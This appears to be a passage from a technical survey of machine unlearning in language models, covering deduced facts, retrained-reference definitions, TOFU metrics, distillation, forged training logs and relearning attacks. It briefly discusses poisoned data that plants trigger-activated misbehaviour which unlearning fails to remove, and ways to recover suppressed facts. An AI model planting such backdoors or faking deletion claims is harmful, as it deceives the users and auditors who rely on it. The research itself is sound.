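When the model is retrained without the birth-year document, its training data contains no statement that Ellinwood was born in 1957. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper, Bogen and colleagues, offers two terms for this situation. *Observed information* is data the model received during training. *Latent information* is anything else that someone can derive or elicit from the model because of the patterns it learned. In the paper's example, the training data includes statements that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The inference that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information, and it may be false because he could be joining by video.

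They add a category of higher-order concepts, such as "Spiderman", gravity or mathematical reasoning, which combine many pieces of both kinds of information. They admit that the line between a complicated piece of latent information and a concept is arbitrary.

Deleting data and retraining directly affects only observed information. The effect on latent information depends on the data that remains. For example, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. With respect to those images, it is equivalent to a model retrained after they were deleted. But its training data included people's own photographs of the character, such as those taken at Disney World, and the model still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked.

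Users can also supply information that the model lacks. Cooper and colleagues describe someone who gives a model a person's address and demographic details and gets back a guess about that person's health, based on patterns from similar people whose data remained in the training set. A fair test for a fact has to exclude answers inferred from details in the prompt. If an examiner tells a model with no information about Ellinwood that she was 34 in 1991, and the model gives her birth year as 1957, the answer shows only that the model can subtract.

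### Facts that follow from other facts

Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the model also knows that the tower is in Paris, the two statements together imply the deleted fact.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) formalize this worry in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. By their definition, a model has "deeply" unlearned a fact only if the fact lies outside the *deductive closure* of the facts the model retains, which is those facts and everything that can be deduced from them by repeatedly applying a fixed list of rules. For instance, removing "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" is not enough if the model retains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

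They tested four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models that they had fine-tuned on a hundred invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Gradient ascent could remove a single target fact with little other damage. Deep unlearning, which also requires removing enough other facts to block the deduction of the target, was harder. On average over 55 target facts, no method removed at least 80% of a sufficient set of facts while keeping 80% of the rest. The best result kept 77%, even though each test targeted only one fact.

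Real facts rarely support each other so neatly. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), Rongzhe Wei and colleagues took 200 facts from a large public database that each of two models had learned, and collected the related facts that the models retained after unlearning. A stronger language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how well it could infer each unlearned fact from the related ones. Counting such inferences lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half. For example, one model had become uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and retained the fact that this company owned Brookfield Place.

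These results support the argument that a fact was never removed if anyone can derive it from what the model retains. The argument is persuasive in the case of someone who wants her birth year kept private, because she has no reason to care how a stranger learns it.

As a general account of removal, it is too strict. It would count the retrained model as never having lost the contents of a document that it never saw. It also confuses what the model holds with what someone else can infer from it. The architects example is the judge's inference, and a shaky one, since a firm can be known for its work with a company without having designed all of that company's buildings. Even the family rule is fallible, because Wyatt could be Camila's stepson. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on a judge in their definition, which counts a fact as unlearned only relative to the reasoning power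 of a particular adversary. When they compared their judge with three PhD students, it sometimes found routes among 50 to 100 related facts that the students missed, and sometimes overlooked steps that the students saw. So a model whose weights haven't changed can go from "unlearned" to "not unlearned" when a better reasoner examines it, which makes sense for a measure of exposure but is odd for a description of what the model contains.

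### Where to stop

The usual reply to the argument is that removing everything that implies a fact has no clear stopping point. To keep a model from deducing Ellinwood's birth year, a developer could remove only her age, only the date of the newspaper or, in principle, only the model's ability to subtract. Nothing about the target favours one of these choices over the others.

Wu and colleagues found the same freedom in what to remove in their invented families. They call a set of facts minimal if removing it blocks the deduction and removing any smaller part of it does not. For more than half of the facts in their data, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets, and a single target could require removing more than ten facts. They score each method against whichever minimal set it came closest to removing, which is fair to the method but does not settle which facts should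 be removed.

Removing everything that supports a fact avoids the choice but can do severe damage. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried it with facts about Harry Potter characters. If Ron and Ginny have the same father, for example, they must be siblings. The researchers searched each model for chains of facts leading to a target, then compared unlearning only the targets, unlearning every fact in the chains as well, and unlearning a "minimum cut". The minimum cut removes just enough facts to break every chain found, preferring facts for which the model's confidence is lower. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Gemma 4 31B. "Chains broken" is a score for how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, and "neighbouring facts" is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

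| What the model unlearned | Chains broken | Neighbouring facts | Reasoning test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

The perfect score in the third row is not evidence of targeted removal. A chain counts as broken when the model gets any fact in it wrong, and this model also changed its answer on every neighbouring fact and solved none of the reasoning problems. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 0.760 to 0.738. The same treatment did less damage to Qwen3.5-27B, where it scored 0.963 and lowered the reasoning score from 0.900 to 0.874, although 29% of the answers about neighbouring facts changed.

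The minimum cut provides a stopping point, but that point depends on which chains the search found. On Gemma, a search that relied on the model's replies found 828 valid chains. When Wang and colleagues also decoded names from the model's middle layers, the number rose to 1,376, and a graph built from the books yielded 2,794. They acknowledge that nobody can list all the related knowledge in a model.

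The objection therefore defeats only the unqualified demand to remove whatever implies a fact. Researchers test narrower versions, which fix a list of rules, a maximum chain length or a particular judge in advance, and an unlearning method can meet or fail these. But as Yoon and colleagues point out, none of these limits follows from the training data, so a claim to have removed a fact in this sense has to state them.

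### Abilities

Removing a model's ability to subtract in order to protect one birth year would be absurd, but sometimes the ability itself is at issue. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who, without permission, trains a model on worked mathematical solutions produced by another company's model, and later has to unlearn them. If the model then refused the questions in that dataset, it would pass an ordinary test, but it might still solve new problems better than it could have without the solutions. Yoon and colleagues call this lasting effect of the withdrawn data a *derived capability*, and propose testing for it with problems unlike those in the forget set.

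The slides for Yoon, Jun and No's (2026) conference talk, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, say without qualification that a model retrained without the examples loses the ability. The paper rightly makes a narrower claim, that the unlearned model has to lose the ability only as far as the retrained reference lacks it. If the remaining data contain enough mathematics, for example, the reference will be as good at it as the original model, and an unlearned model that becomes worse has lost an ability it should have kept. The target is still the influence of data, and the ability is evidence of that influence.

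Poisoned data give a cleaner test because an attacker designs them to change how a model behaves rather than to teach it sentences. They may, for example, make it misbehave whenever a trigger appears. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and existing unlearning methods often left the planted behaviour in place.

The target can also be an ability itself, whatever data it came from, in which case the forget set serves only as a sample of problems that require it. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) uses school mathematics problems and Python exercises in this way and tests the model on problems that were not in the forget set. In such experiments, it can be unclear where one ability ends and another begins. When the researchers deleted neurons to remove coding but keep mathematics, one model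 produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons, probably because the two skills share neurons.

*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) tests a finer distinction, trying to remove skill in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability while keeping other mathematics. The model had learned these skills through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Gradient ascent sharply reduced its success on the targets, but also lowered it by more than ten percentage points on other topics from the same collection and by more than six on school mathematics. Adding a term to protect the retain set prevented most of this damage but also nearly all of the unlearning, as correct answers on the 150 target problems fell only from 45 to 44.

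In the first result, part of the loss in algebra may belong to a correct removal, since a model that had never practised geometry might be worse at algebra too. Any further loss would be collateral damage from a crude method. Separating the two would require a reference model, and for broad abilities there may be no such model even in principle. For this reason, Triantafillou and colleagues exclude skills like edge detection, the ability to find outlines in an image, from their definition. So many different examples could teach edge detection that no particular subset of the data is the natural one to leave out.

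## Indistinguishability from a model never trained on the data

Under the classic definition, unlearning has succeeded if nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from a reference model retrained without the data. There is a natural reference model for unlearning a single document, but not for unlearning an ability such as edge detection.

As before, A is the training procedure, A(D) the original model and A(D \ S) the retrained reference. Let U be the model that an unlearning method makes out of A(D). Exact unlearning, as Yoon and colleagues define it, requires that

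Pr[U ∈ R] = Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R]

for every set R of possible models. R might contain all models that answer 1957, for example, or all models whose first weight is positive.

The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two retrained references will differ in their weights and may guess different years for Ellinwood. Requiring the unlearned model to equal one of them would therefore make no sense. But over many runs each outcome has a frequency, and the frequencies for unlearning and retraining can match.

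Exact equality is rarely attainable for a large model without retraining. The usual relaxation, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* takes from work by Neel and colleagues in 2021, has two tolerances:

Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a fixed additional amount by which they may differ. Setting both to zero recovers the exact definition. The inequalities must hold for every R, every dataset and every forget set, so they describe an unlearning method and not any single model it produces.

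### How silence gives the deletion away

Let R be the set of models that pick 1957 from the four years on offer. The retrained reference has to guess, so it picks 1957 in 25% of runs. Suppose the unlearned model never does. The first inequality becomes

0.25 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

and since ε only multiplies a zero, δ must be at least 0.25 however large ε is. Now suppose that another method leaves a trace of the fact, so that its model picks 1957 in 40% of runs. An ε of 0.47 covers that gap with no δ at all, because 0.40 is e^0.47 times 0.25. On this question, then, the method that leaves a little knowledge behind comes closer to the definition than the one that silences the model completely.

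The gap widens with more questions. A model that guesses independently on twenty people like Ellinwood gets at least one year right with probability 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. If the unlearned model never gets one right, δ must be at least 0.997, which is close to 1, where the definition would permit anything. An observer who sees twenty wrong answers out of twenty can be fairly sure that somebody deleted these facts.

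In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that unlearned models can behave unlike models never trained on the deleted data. They asked language models about the profession of an invented author's father. Three models retrained without the data, differing only in random seed, gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. After NPO, the probability was about one in ten trillion, and after gradient ascent the model just repeated the word "narratives". Image generators showed a similar difference. Retrained models that had never seen a Van Gogh drew him in a consistent but wrong style, whereas some unlearned models drew pictures with no particular style, and only when the prompt named a deleted artist. Cho and colleagues call this a Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention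 to it.

Where the remaining data lets the retrained reference work out the year, the unlearned model has to give it equally often.

### Weights, outputs and the TOFU test

In the inequalities above, R is a set of weights. Yoon and colleagues note that one can also compare behaviour, meaning the outputs for some range of prompts. The version for weights is stronger because a model's weights fix its output probabilities, so if the weights have the same distribution, the outputs do too. The reverse does not hold. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs.

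Nobody can check the stronger version directly on a large model, because each expensive training run yields only one sample from a distribution over billions of weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a statistical condition on outputs. Even comparing outputs is expensive when it takes many runs. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of the model, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for language models.

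Their *TOFU* benchmark therefore compares one unlearned model with one retrained reference. For each question in the forget set it computes

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer

after adjusting each probability for the length of the answer. The right answer appears in a paraphrase, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. For the four models in the table of birth-year probabilities (with three wrong answers instead of five), the truth ratio is about 0.02 for the original model, 1.0 for the retrained reference and 0.36 for model A, which had half-suppressed the year. For model B, which avoided the year, it is enormous. Both kinds of failure therefore show up as a departure from the reference.

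A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios over the whole forget set. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is called the *forget quality*. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference between the models. The forget quality was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ when an original model was compared with a retrained reference on the questions about 20 authors.

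The four methods that Maini and colleagues tried did badly. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 when unlearning two authors, even with twice the usual amount of unlearning. With ten authors, some models reached a high forget quality, but by then they had lost much of their usefulness on other questions.

Passing the test would also prove less than the formal definition requires. The test compares distributions across questions, not across training runs, and a high p-value means only that the test detected no difference in one statistic over 40 to 400 questions. It doesn't compare the models question by question, so two models could have the same distribution of truth ratios while knowing different facts.

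Forget quality also depends on how the right answer is worded. When Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn two authors, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited original answers word for word. Scoring it on the original wording instead of the paraphrases made the result much worse. Even a score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the 0.05 needed to pass the benchmark's test, so reporting the improvement without the threshold is misleading.

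As an alternative, Cho and colleagues sample 100 answers per question from both the unlearned model and a retrained reference, and measure how much less probable the other model finds them. They add the results for the two directions, and the sum is zero if the models behave identically. Comparing references retrained with different seeds gives a realistic baseline. None of five unlearning methods came near that baseline, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further from the reference as unlearning continued. Researchers still use forget quality, for example in *TULIP*. However, Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use the *TOFU* data without a retrained reference and count missing answers as forgetting.

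### Equal outputs, unequal models

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reproducing the reference model's outputs would be enough for unlearning. It gave a model the best possible training signal, the outputs of the retrained reference.

In one setting, the original language model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, while its retrained reference was trained only on the English. In a second setting, the original model was trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while the reference had extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems. Two students were then trained to imitate the reference on both the retain set and the forget set, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The training loss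 was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. It fell almost to zero for both students.

At this point all three models behaved nearly identically. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates. The student that started from the original model regained Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the reference. The student that started from random weights learned at almost the same pace as the reference. The ordering was the same at every learning rate.

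Fine-tuning can separate models that agree on their outputs because each step depends on how the outputs would change if the weights moved slightly, and that depends on the weights themselves. The first student had apparently kept most of the machinery for Korean and learned not to use it. The second never had that machinery, and the reference's outputs could not supply it. In terms of the formal definition, let R be the set of models that relearn Korean within a certain number of steps. The first student falls into R and the reference does not, so the student fails the version for weights while nearly passing the version for outputs. (Whether relearning speed should be a criterion in its own right is a separate matter.)

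The match in outputs was not perfect, and it covered only text like the retain and forget sets. The small remaining difference could in principle matter, but the random student had a similar one and did not relearn quickly, so the starting weights better explain the fast relearning. Two models can therefore differ even when their outputs match as closely as anyone is likely to measure.

### Distilling instead of retraining

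A developer who already had a retrained reference would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model in its place. They applied gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which pushes the output probabilities on the forget set towards uniform, and then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate the result. They call this *unlearn-and-distill*. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference.

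The quality of the teacher affected how well the student resisted relearning. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to retain and 6.8% on those it was supposed to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU student resisted relearning less well.

These students would probably fail the test on outputs, although they relearn at a similar speed to the reference. A MaxEnt teacher spreads its probability almost evenly over all tokens when given Korean text, which a model trained only on English would hardly do, so the probabilities would presumably distinguish the student from the reference. A model can therefore be close to the reference in either its outputs or what its weights retain without being close in the other.

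Training a new student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α) · W + αβ · N

where W is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights like those at the start of training. The noise scale β matters less than α, which controls how much of the old model survives. At α = 0 the student is the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it is entirely new. Training on the unlearned model's outputs then restores the abilities that the damage has destroyed.

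More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear, and even a damage level of α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about α = 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires finding everything that belongs to the forget set.

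The saving in labels may matter more than the saving in compute, since 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining is still too much for most deletion requests. The method makes more sense when a developer already plans to distil a model, as many do to get a smaller or cheaper one.

The evidence from a realistic model is also weaker. On Gemma-2-2B and the hazardous-knowledge questions of the WMDP benchmark, UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pre-training data.

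### The same weights with and without the data

The methods discussed so far fail to match a model retrained without the data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) challenge the use of that model as a standard. They argue that if a definition counts a document as unlearned whenever training without it could have produced the model's weights, it can classify the same weights as both unlearned and not unlearned.

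At each training step, the algorithm takes a minibatch, a small random group of examples, and moves the weights by the average of the changes computed from each example. Different minibatches can produce nearly the same average. Suppose the developer has logged every intermediate model and the minibatch that led to the next one. The developer can replace each minibatch containing Ellinwood's document with one that lacks it but would have caused almost the same change. The edited log is a plausible history of training without the document, yet it ends in the original model, with no weight altered. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

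They prove that suitable substitutes exist when minibatches are large enough. Let b be the size of the minibatch and σ² the variance of the changes that single examples call for. The chance that a minibatch's average lies further than a tolerance τ from the overall mean is at most

σ² / (bτ²)

and two minibatches that both lie within τ of the mean are within 2τ of each other. As b grows, the chance of being able to forge an entire log approaches 1, for any tolerance above zero.

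The proof assumes that both datasets are independent samples from the same source, that logs have a limited length, and that whoever checks the log accepts a small error at each step. Its strongest conclusion also requires that the forger can choose the minibatch size b and draw new data indefinitely. With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.1, a minibatch of 10,000 examples exceeds the allowed error with a probability of at most 1%, but over a log of 1,000 steps the guaranteed probability of success is only about 0.004%. Raising it to 99% requires minibatches of ten million examples. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that forgeable datasets exist but not what they look like. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, however, picking the best of many random minibatches of 1,000 images reduced the error per step to about 10⁻⁶.

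This defeats any definition that requires only that some training run without the data could have produced these weights. It is a much weaker objection to the definition in terms of probabilities, which compares how often outcomes occur. A run without Ellinwood's document could conceivably produce a model that gives 1957 a probability of 0.94, but if A draws its minibatches at random, that will almost never happen. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could also change how often each minibatch is drawn until the distributions agree. But that would replace A with a different training procedure, and the definition holds A fixed.

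The tolerance in the log also helps a forger. A checker restarts from the recorded weights at every step, so small errors never accumulate in the check, even though a document's small effects may well have accumulated in the model.

Despite these objections, Thudi and colleagues are still right that someone who sees only a finished model, or even a full log, cannot be certain which procedure produced the model. They infer that a developer can credibly claim only to have run a particular algorithm, and must let outsiders check that claim. *zkUnlearner* (2025) pursues this idea with cryptographic proofs.

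Other researchers have questioned how practical forging is. Baluta and colleagues argued that a checker with the same hardware, software and random seeds should accept no error at all, and that existing attacks cannot achieve zero error. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues consider this too strict, because the original hardware is often unavailable. They found that the same step on two different graphics cards could differ by about 10⁻⁶ even with randomness switched off, but that forging usually leaves far larger errors than this noise. When the forger had to replace every example in a minibatch, the error at ordinary numerical precision was at least 10,000 times the largest noise they observed. When only one example needed replacing, the gap ranged from about tenfold to nearly 100,000-fold, and with one low-precision number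 format it sometimes disappeared. Their largest network had under six million weights, so these figures may not carry over to language models.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of data points that could replace a given one shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance. Under further assumptions, they extend the result to other models and to minibatches. A random data point will almost never work as a replacement, so a forger needs unusual data, which a statistical test could in principle detect. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the minibatch grow, while Dixit and colleagues shrink the tolerance.

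### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train a language model in stages, for instance on general text, then on instructions, then on refusals. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) asks whether one unlearning method can work for models that went through the same stages in different orders. It considers *local* methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which compute their updates from the forget set alone.

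Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down, so that many different weights fit equally well and the order of training influences which ones the model ends up with. The simplest case shows why this matters. Let a model predict y as θx. A gradient-ascent step of size η on the squared error changes θ to θ + 2ηx(θx − y). If a second model with weight θ′ takes the same step, the difference between them becomes

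(θ − θ′)(1 + 2ηx²)

The y has cancelled out, and the gap has grown. If 2ηx² is 0.1, fifty steps multiply the gap by 117. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap also grows this way in models with many weights, along the directions that the forget set involves, and that the two models' predictions on new data also diverge exponentially. After enough steps, at most one of the two models can be close to any given retrained reference.

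Giving each order of training its own reference model would only postpone the problem, because the two references stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep moving apart. The more serious limitation is that gradient ascent ruins a model anyway if it runs long enough, so a failure after many steps is unsurprising. The more important question is whether order has an effect early in unlearning.

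Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages on instructions, *TOFU* author profiles, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They tried the refusal stage in each of the four positions, kept the other stages in the same order, and then unlearned the refusals. The table shows how far the average log probability of refusal phrases fell after one pass of gradient ascent.

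| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |

For the smallest Llama, this means the probability fell by a factor of about 2,700 when the refusals came first and 1.2 when they came last. The most recently learned material was the slowest to be unlearned in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. Side effects also varied. For the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

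Training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a separate experiment, a Llama model learned two wordings of each unsafe answer, along with a refusal, in six orders. Gradient ascent on one wording left the other intact in four orders and suppressed both in the other two. The same algorithm can therefore produce shallow or deeper forgetting depending on the model's training history, which someone who downloads an open model may not know.

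These experiments did not include retrained references. They show that the outcome depends on training history, so the models cannot all match a single reference, but each might still match a reference trained in its own order. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) studies a related but separate effect, in which the starting model is fixed and the order of deletion requests varies.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages cannot match the retrained reference if it uses only the forget set and doesn't know the training history. They prove this only for linear regression, and their evidence for language models is experimental. The result doesn't cover methods that use other data, such as gradient difference, RMU and UNDO. UNDO repairs its damaged student model on unlabelled pre-training text, and the more of the old weights it overwrites, the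 less the weights should reflect the original training order.

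## No information about the fact left in the weights

Testing whether an unlearned model matches a retrained reference requires the reference, or at least knowledge of how it would behave. Deeb and Roger propose a criterion that requires neither, based on what the unlearned weights would have been if the fact had been different.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the only document about Marta Ellinwood gives her birth year as 1957 or 1958. A developer trains a model on data that includes the document, then applies an unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody who examines the resulting weights can guess which year the document gave with better than chance accuracy. The weights may still vary from run to run, but that variation doesn't depend on the coin toss.

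In symbols, Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method fully removes the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information.

### Counting in bits

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the weights:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

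A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely years has 2 bits. Let W be the unlearned weights. H(Y | W) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the weights and draws every possible inference from them. The mutual information is the difference:

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

Suppose an attacker reads the weights and names the right year in 90% of runs. The only uncertainty left is whether the guess is correct, which amounts to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The weights must therefore still hold at least 0.53 of the original 1 bit, and a better attacker might extract more. The calculation is a simple case of Fano's inequality, which *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies to activations.

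Zero information means that no attacker, however clever, can use the weights to guess the fact better than chance. One successful attack can refute that claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Suppose the signs of two weights agree if the year is 1957 and differ if it is 1958, while each sign alone is positive as often as negative. An attacker who examines the weights one at a time will be right only 50% of the time, even though the two signs together determine the year.

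This criterion is weaker than indistinguishability in one respect. If the unlearned weights have the same distribution as those of a model retrained without the document, and nothing else in the data depends on Ellinwood's birth year, the weights contain no information about the coin toss. The reverse does not hold, because setting every weight to zero removes all information about the year but produces a useless model that anyone could tell from a retrained one. A developer who meets this criterion still has to show separately that the model works.

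### Why nobody may be able to guess the answer

If a newspaper report also gives Ellinwood's age, a different birth year would have meant a different report. Even a model retrained without the deleted document would then have weights that depend on the year.

General knowledge causes the same problem because it lets a model rule out wrong answers, and removing it would mean removing a lot of ordinary history. Deeb and Roger therefore apply the definition only to questions whose answers nobody could practically guess from the rest of the training data, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949.

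### Recovering some facts with the help of others

Nobody can change a historical fact, such as a founding date, to see how a model's weights would differ, or compute mutual information over billions of weights. Deeb and Roger instead estimate the information left in the weights by trying to recover many facts at once and counting how many they recover.

The developer assembles facts that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them does not help anyone guess the last, and splits them at random into two sets, T and V. The unlearning method is applied to both sets. An attacker then gets the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. The best unlearning method is the one that holds up against the strongest attack:

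U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[ accuracy on V after the attack ]

where E is the average over random splits.

They study an attack that retrains the model on T. Since the same unlearning process suppressed both sets, retraining on T may also lift the suppression from V. Yet T contains no information about V, so it should not teach the model those answers. Kodama and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they fine-tuned small networks on the clauses they had not unlearned. Because T and V are independent, the attacker can also train on hundreds of facts without reteaching the answers in V.

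Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They built four datasets:

- *Years* has major events of the twentieth century, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975.
- *MMLU* has exam questions on many subjects, grouped into ten categories with little in common. Four went into T, one into V and five into the retain set.
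- *WMDP-Deduped* has 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark. Aggressive filtering took out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
- *Random Birthdays* has invented names with random birth years, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, which fine-tunes the model on a plain statement of each incorrect option. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the outcome would not depend on a single format. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%. For the attack, they tried six learning rates, kept the best result and averaged over two splits.

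Gradient difference and RMU pushed accuracy on V down, and training on wrong answers did so less. Retraining on T then restored most of what the model had lost. They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three datasets of facts learned in pre-training. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%, which is still 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

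On *Years*, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered the dates. So RMU's failure to remove the dates was not due to the need to protect the rest of the model.

### The invented birthdays

On *Random Birthdays*, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

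An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining recovered these facts too. The dataset had a few duplicate names, so the same person appeared with two different birth years. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them and repeated the experiments, and most of the recovery after those two methods disappeared.

As a control, they also took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. The excess over 25% may come only from picking the highest of many noisy scores. If an original model scored 90%, an accuracy of 31.2% would correspond to a recovery rate of 35%. The corrected result is therefore roughly what you would expect if the information were really gone.

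This is a problem for benchmarks built on invented facts. Experimenters have to add such facts by fine-tuning, and a method that removes a fine-tuned fact may only hide one learned in pre-training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they have only one dataset of this kind. *PULSE* (2025) points out that *TOFU* and two other widely used benchmarks test only fine-tuned knowledge. The concern applies mainly to successes on *TOFU*, which may not carry over to pre-trained knowledge, because a method that fails on its invented authors has probably failed on the easier case.

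In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the unlearning of pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that process images and text. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, fine-tuned the models on the invented material, and applied NPO with identical settings. Performance on the fine-tuned material collapsed during the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained material declined much more slowly.

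They also offer a mathematical reason. Fine-tuned knowledge can in principle disappear at no cost to anything else, because the weights from before fine-tuning would do the job. For pretrained knowledge, they prove under certain assumptions that the loss on other concepts is at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

where γ is how far the score on the target has to fall and μ, K and ε₀ are constants. For large γ, the cost grows roughly with the square of the forgetting required. The proof shows that fine-tuned facts have an easy way out, but not that gradient ascent or NPO finds it. The experiment, for its part, tracked the models' answers and not what retraining could recover. The two results make the birthday finding more plausible without confirming it.

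How a fact enters the model may matter as much as the stage of training. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found it hard to unlearn one fact while keeping others from the same fine-tuning passage, and suggests that this is because the facts are interwoven in a single narrative. Each random birthday stood alone in a short sentence, whereas real facts mostly reach a model in running text, alongside other information it should keep.

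### Facts known to be hidden

A low score after retraining could also mean the attack is too weak. Retraining on T might undo a general tendency not to give birthdays but fail if the model had learned to suppress the birthdays of particular people. Deeb and Roger built a model to check this.

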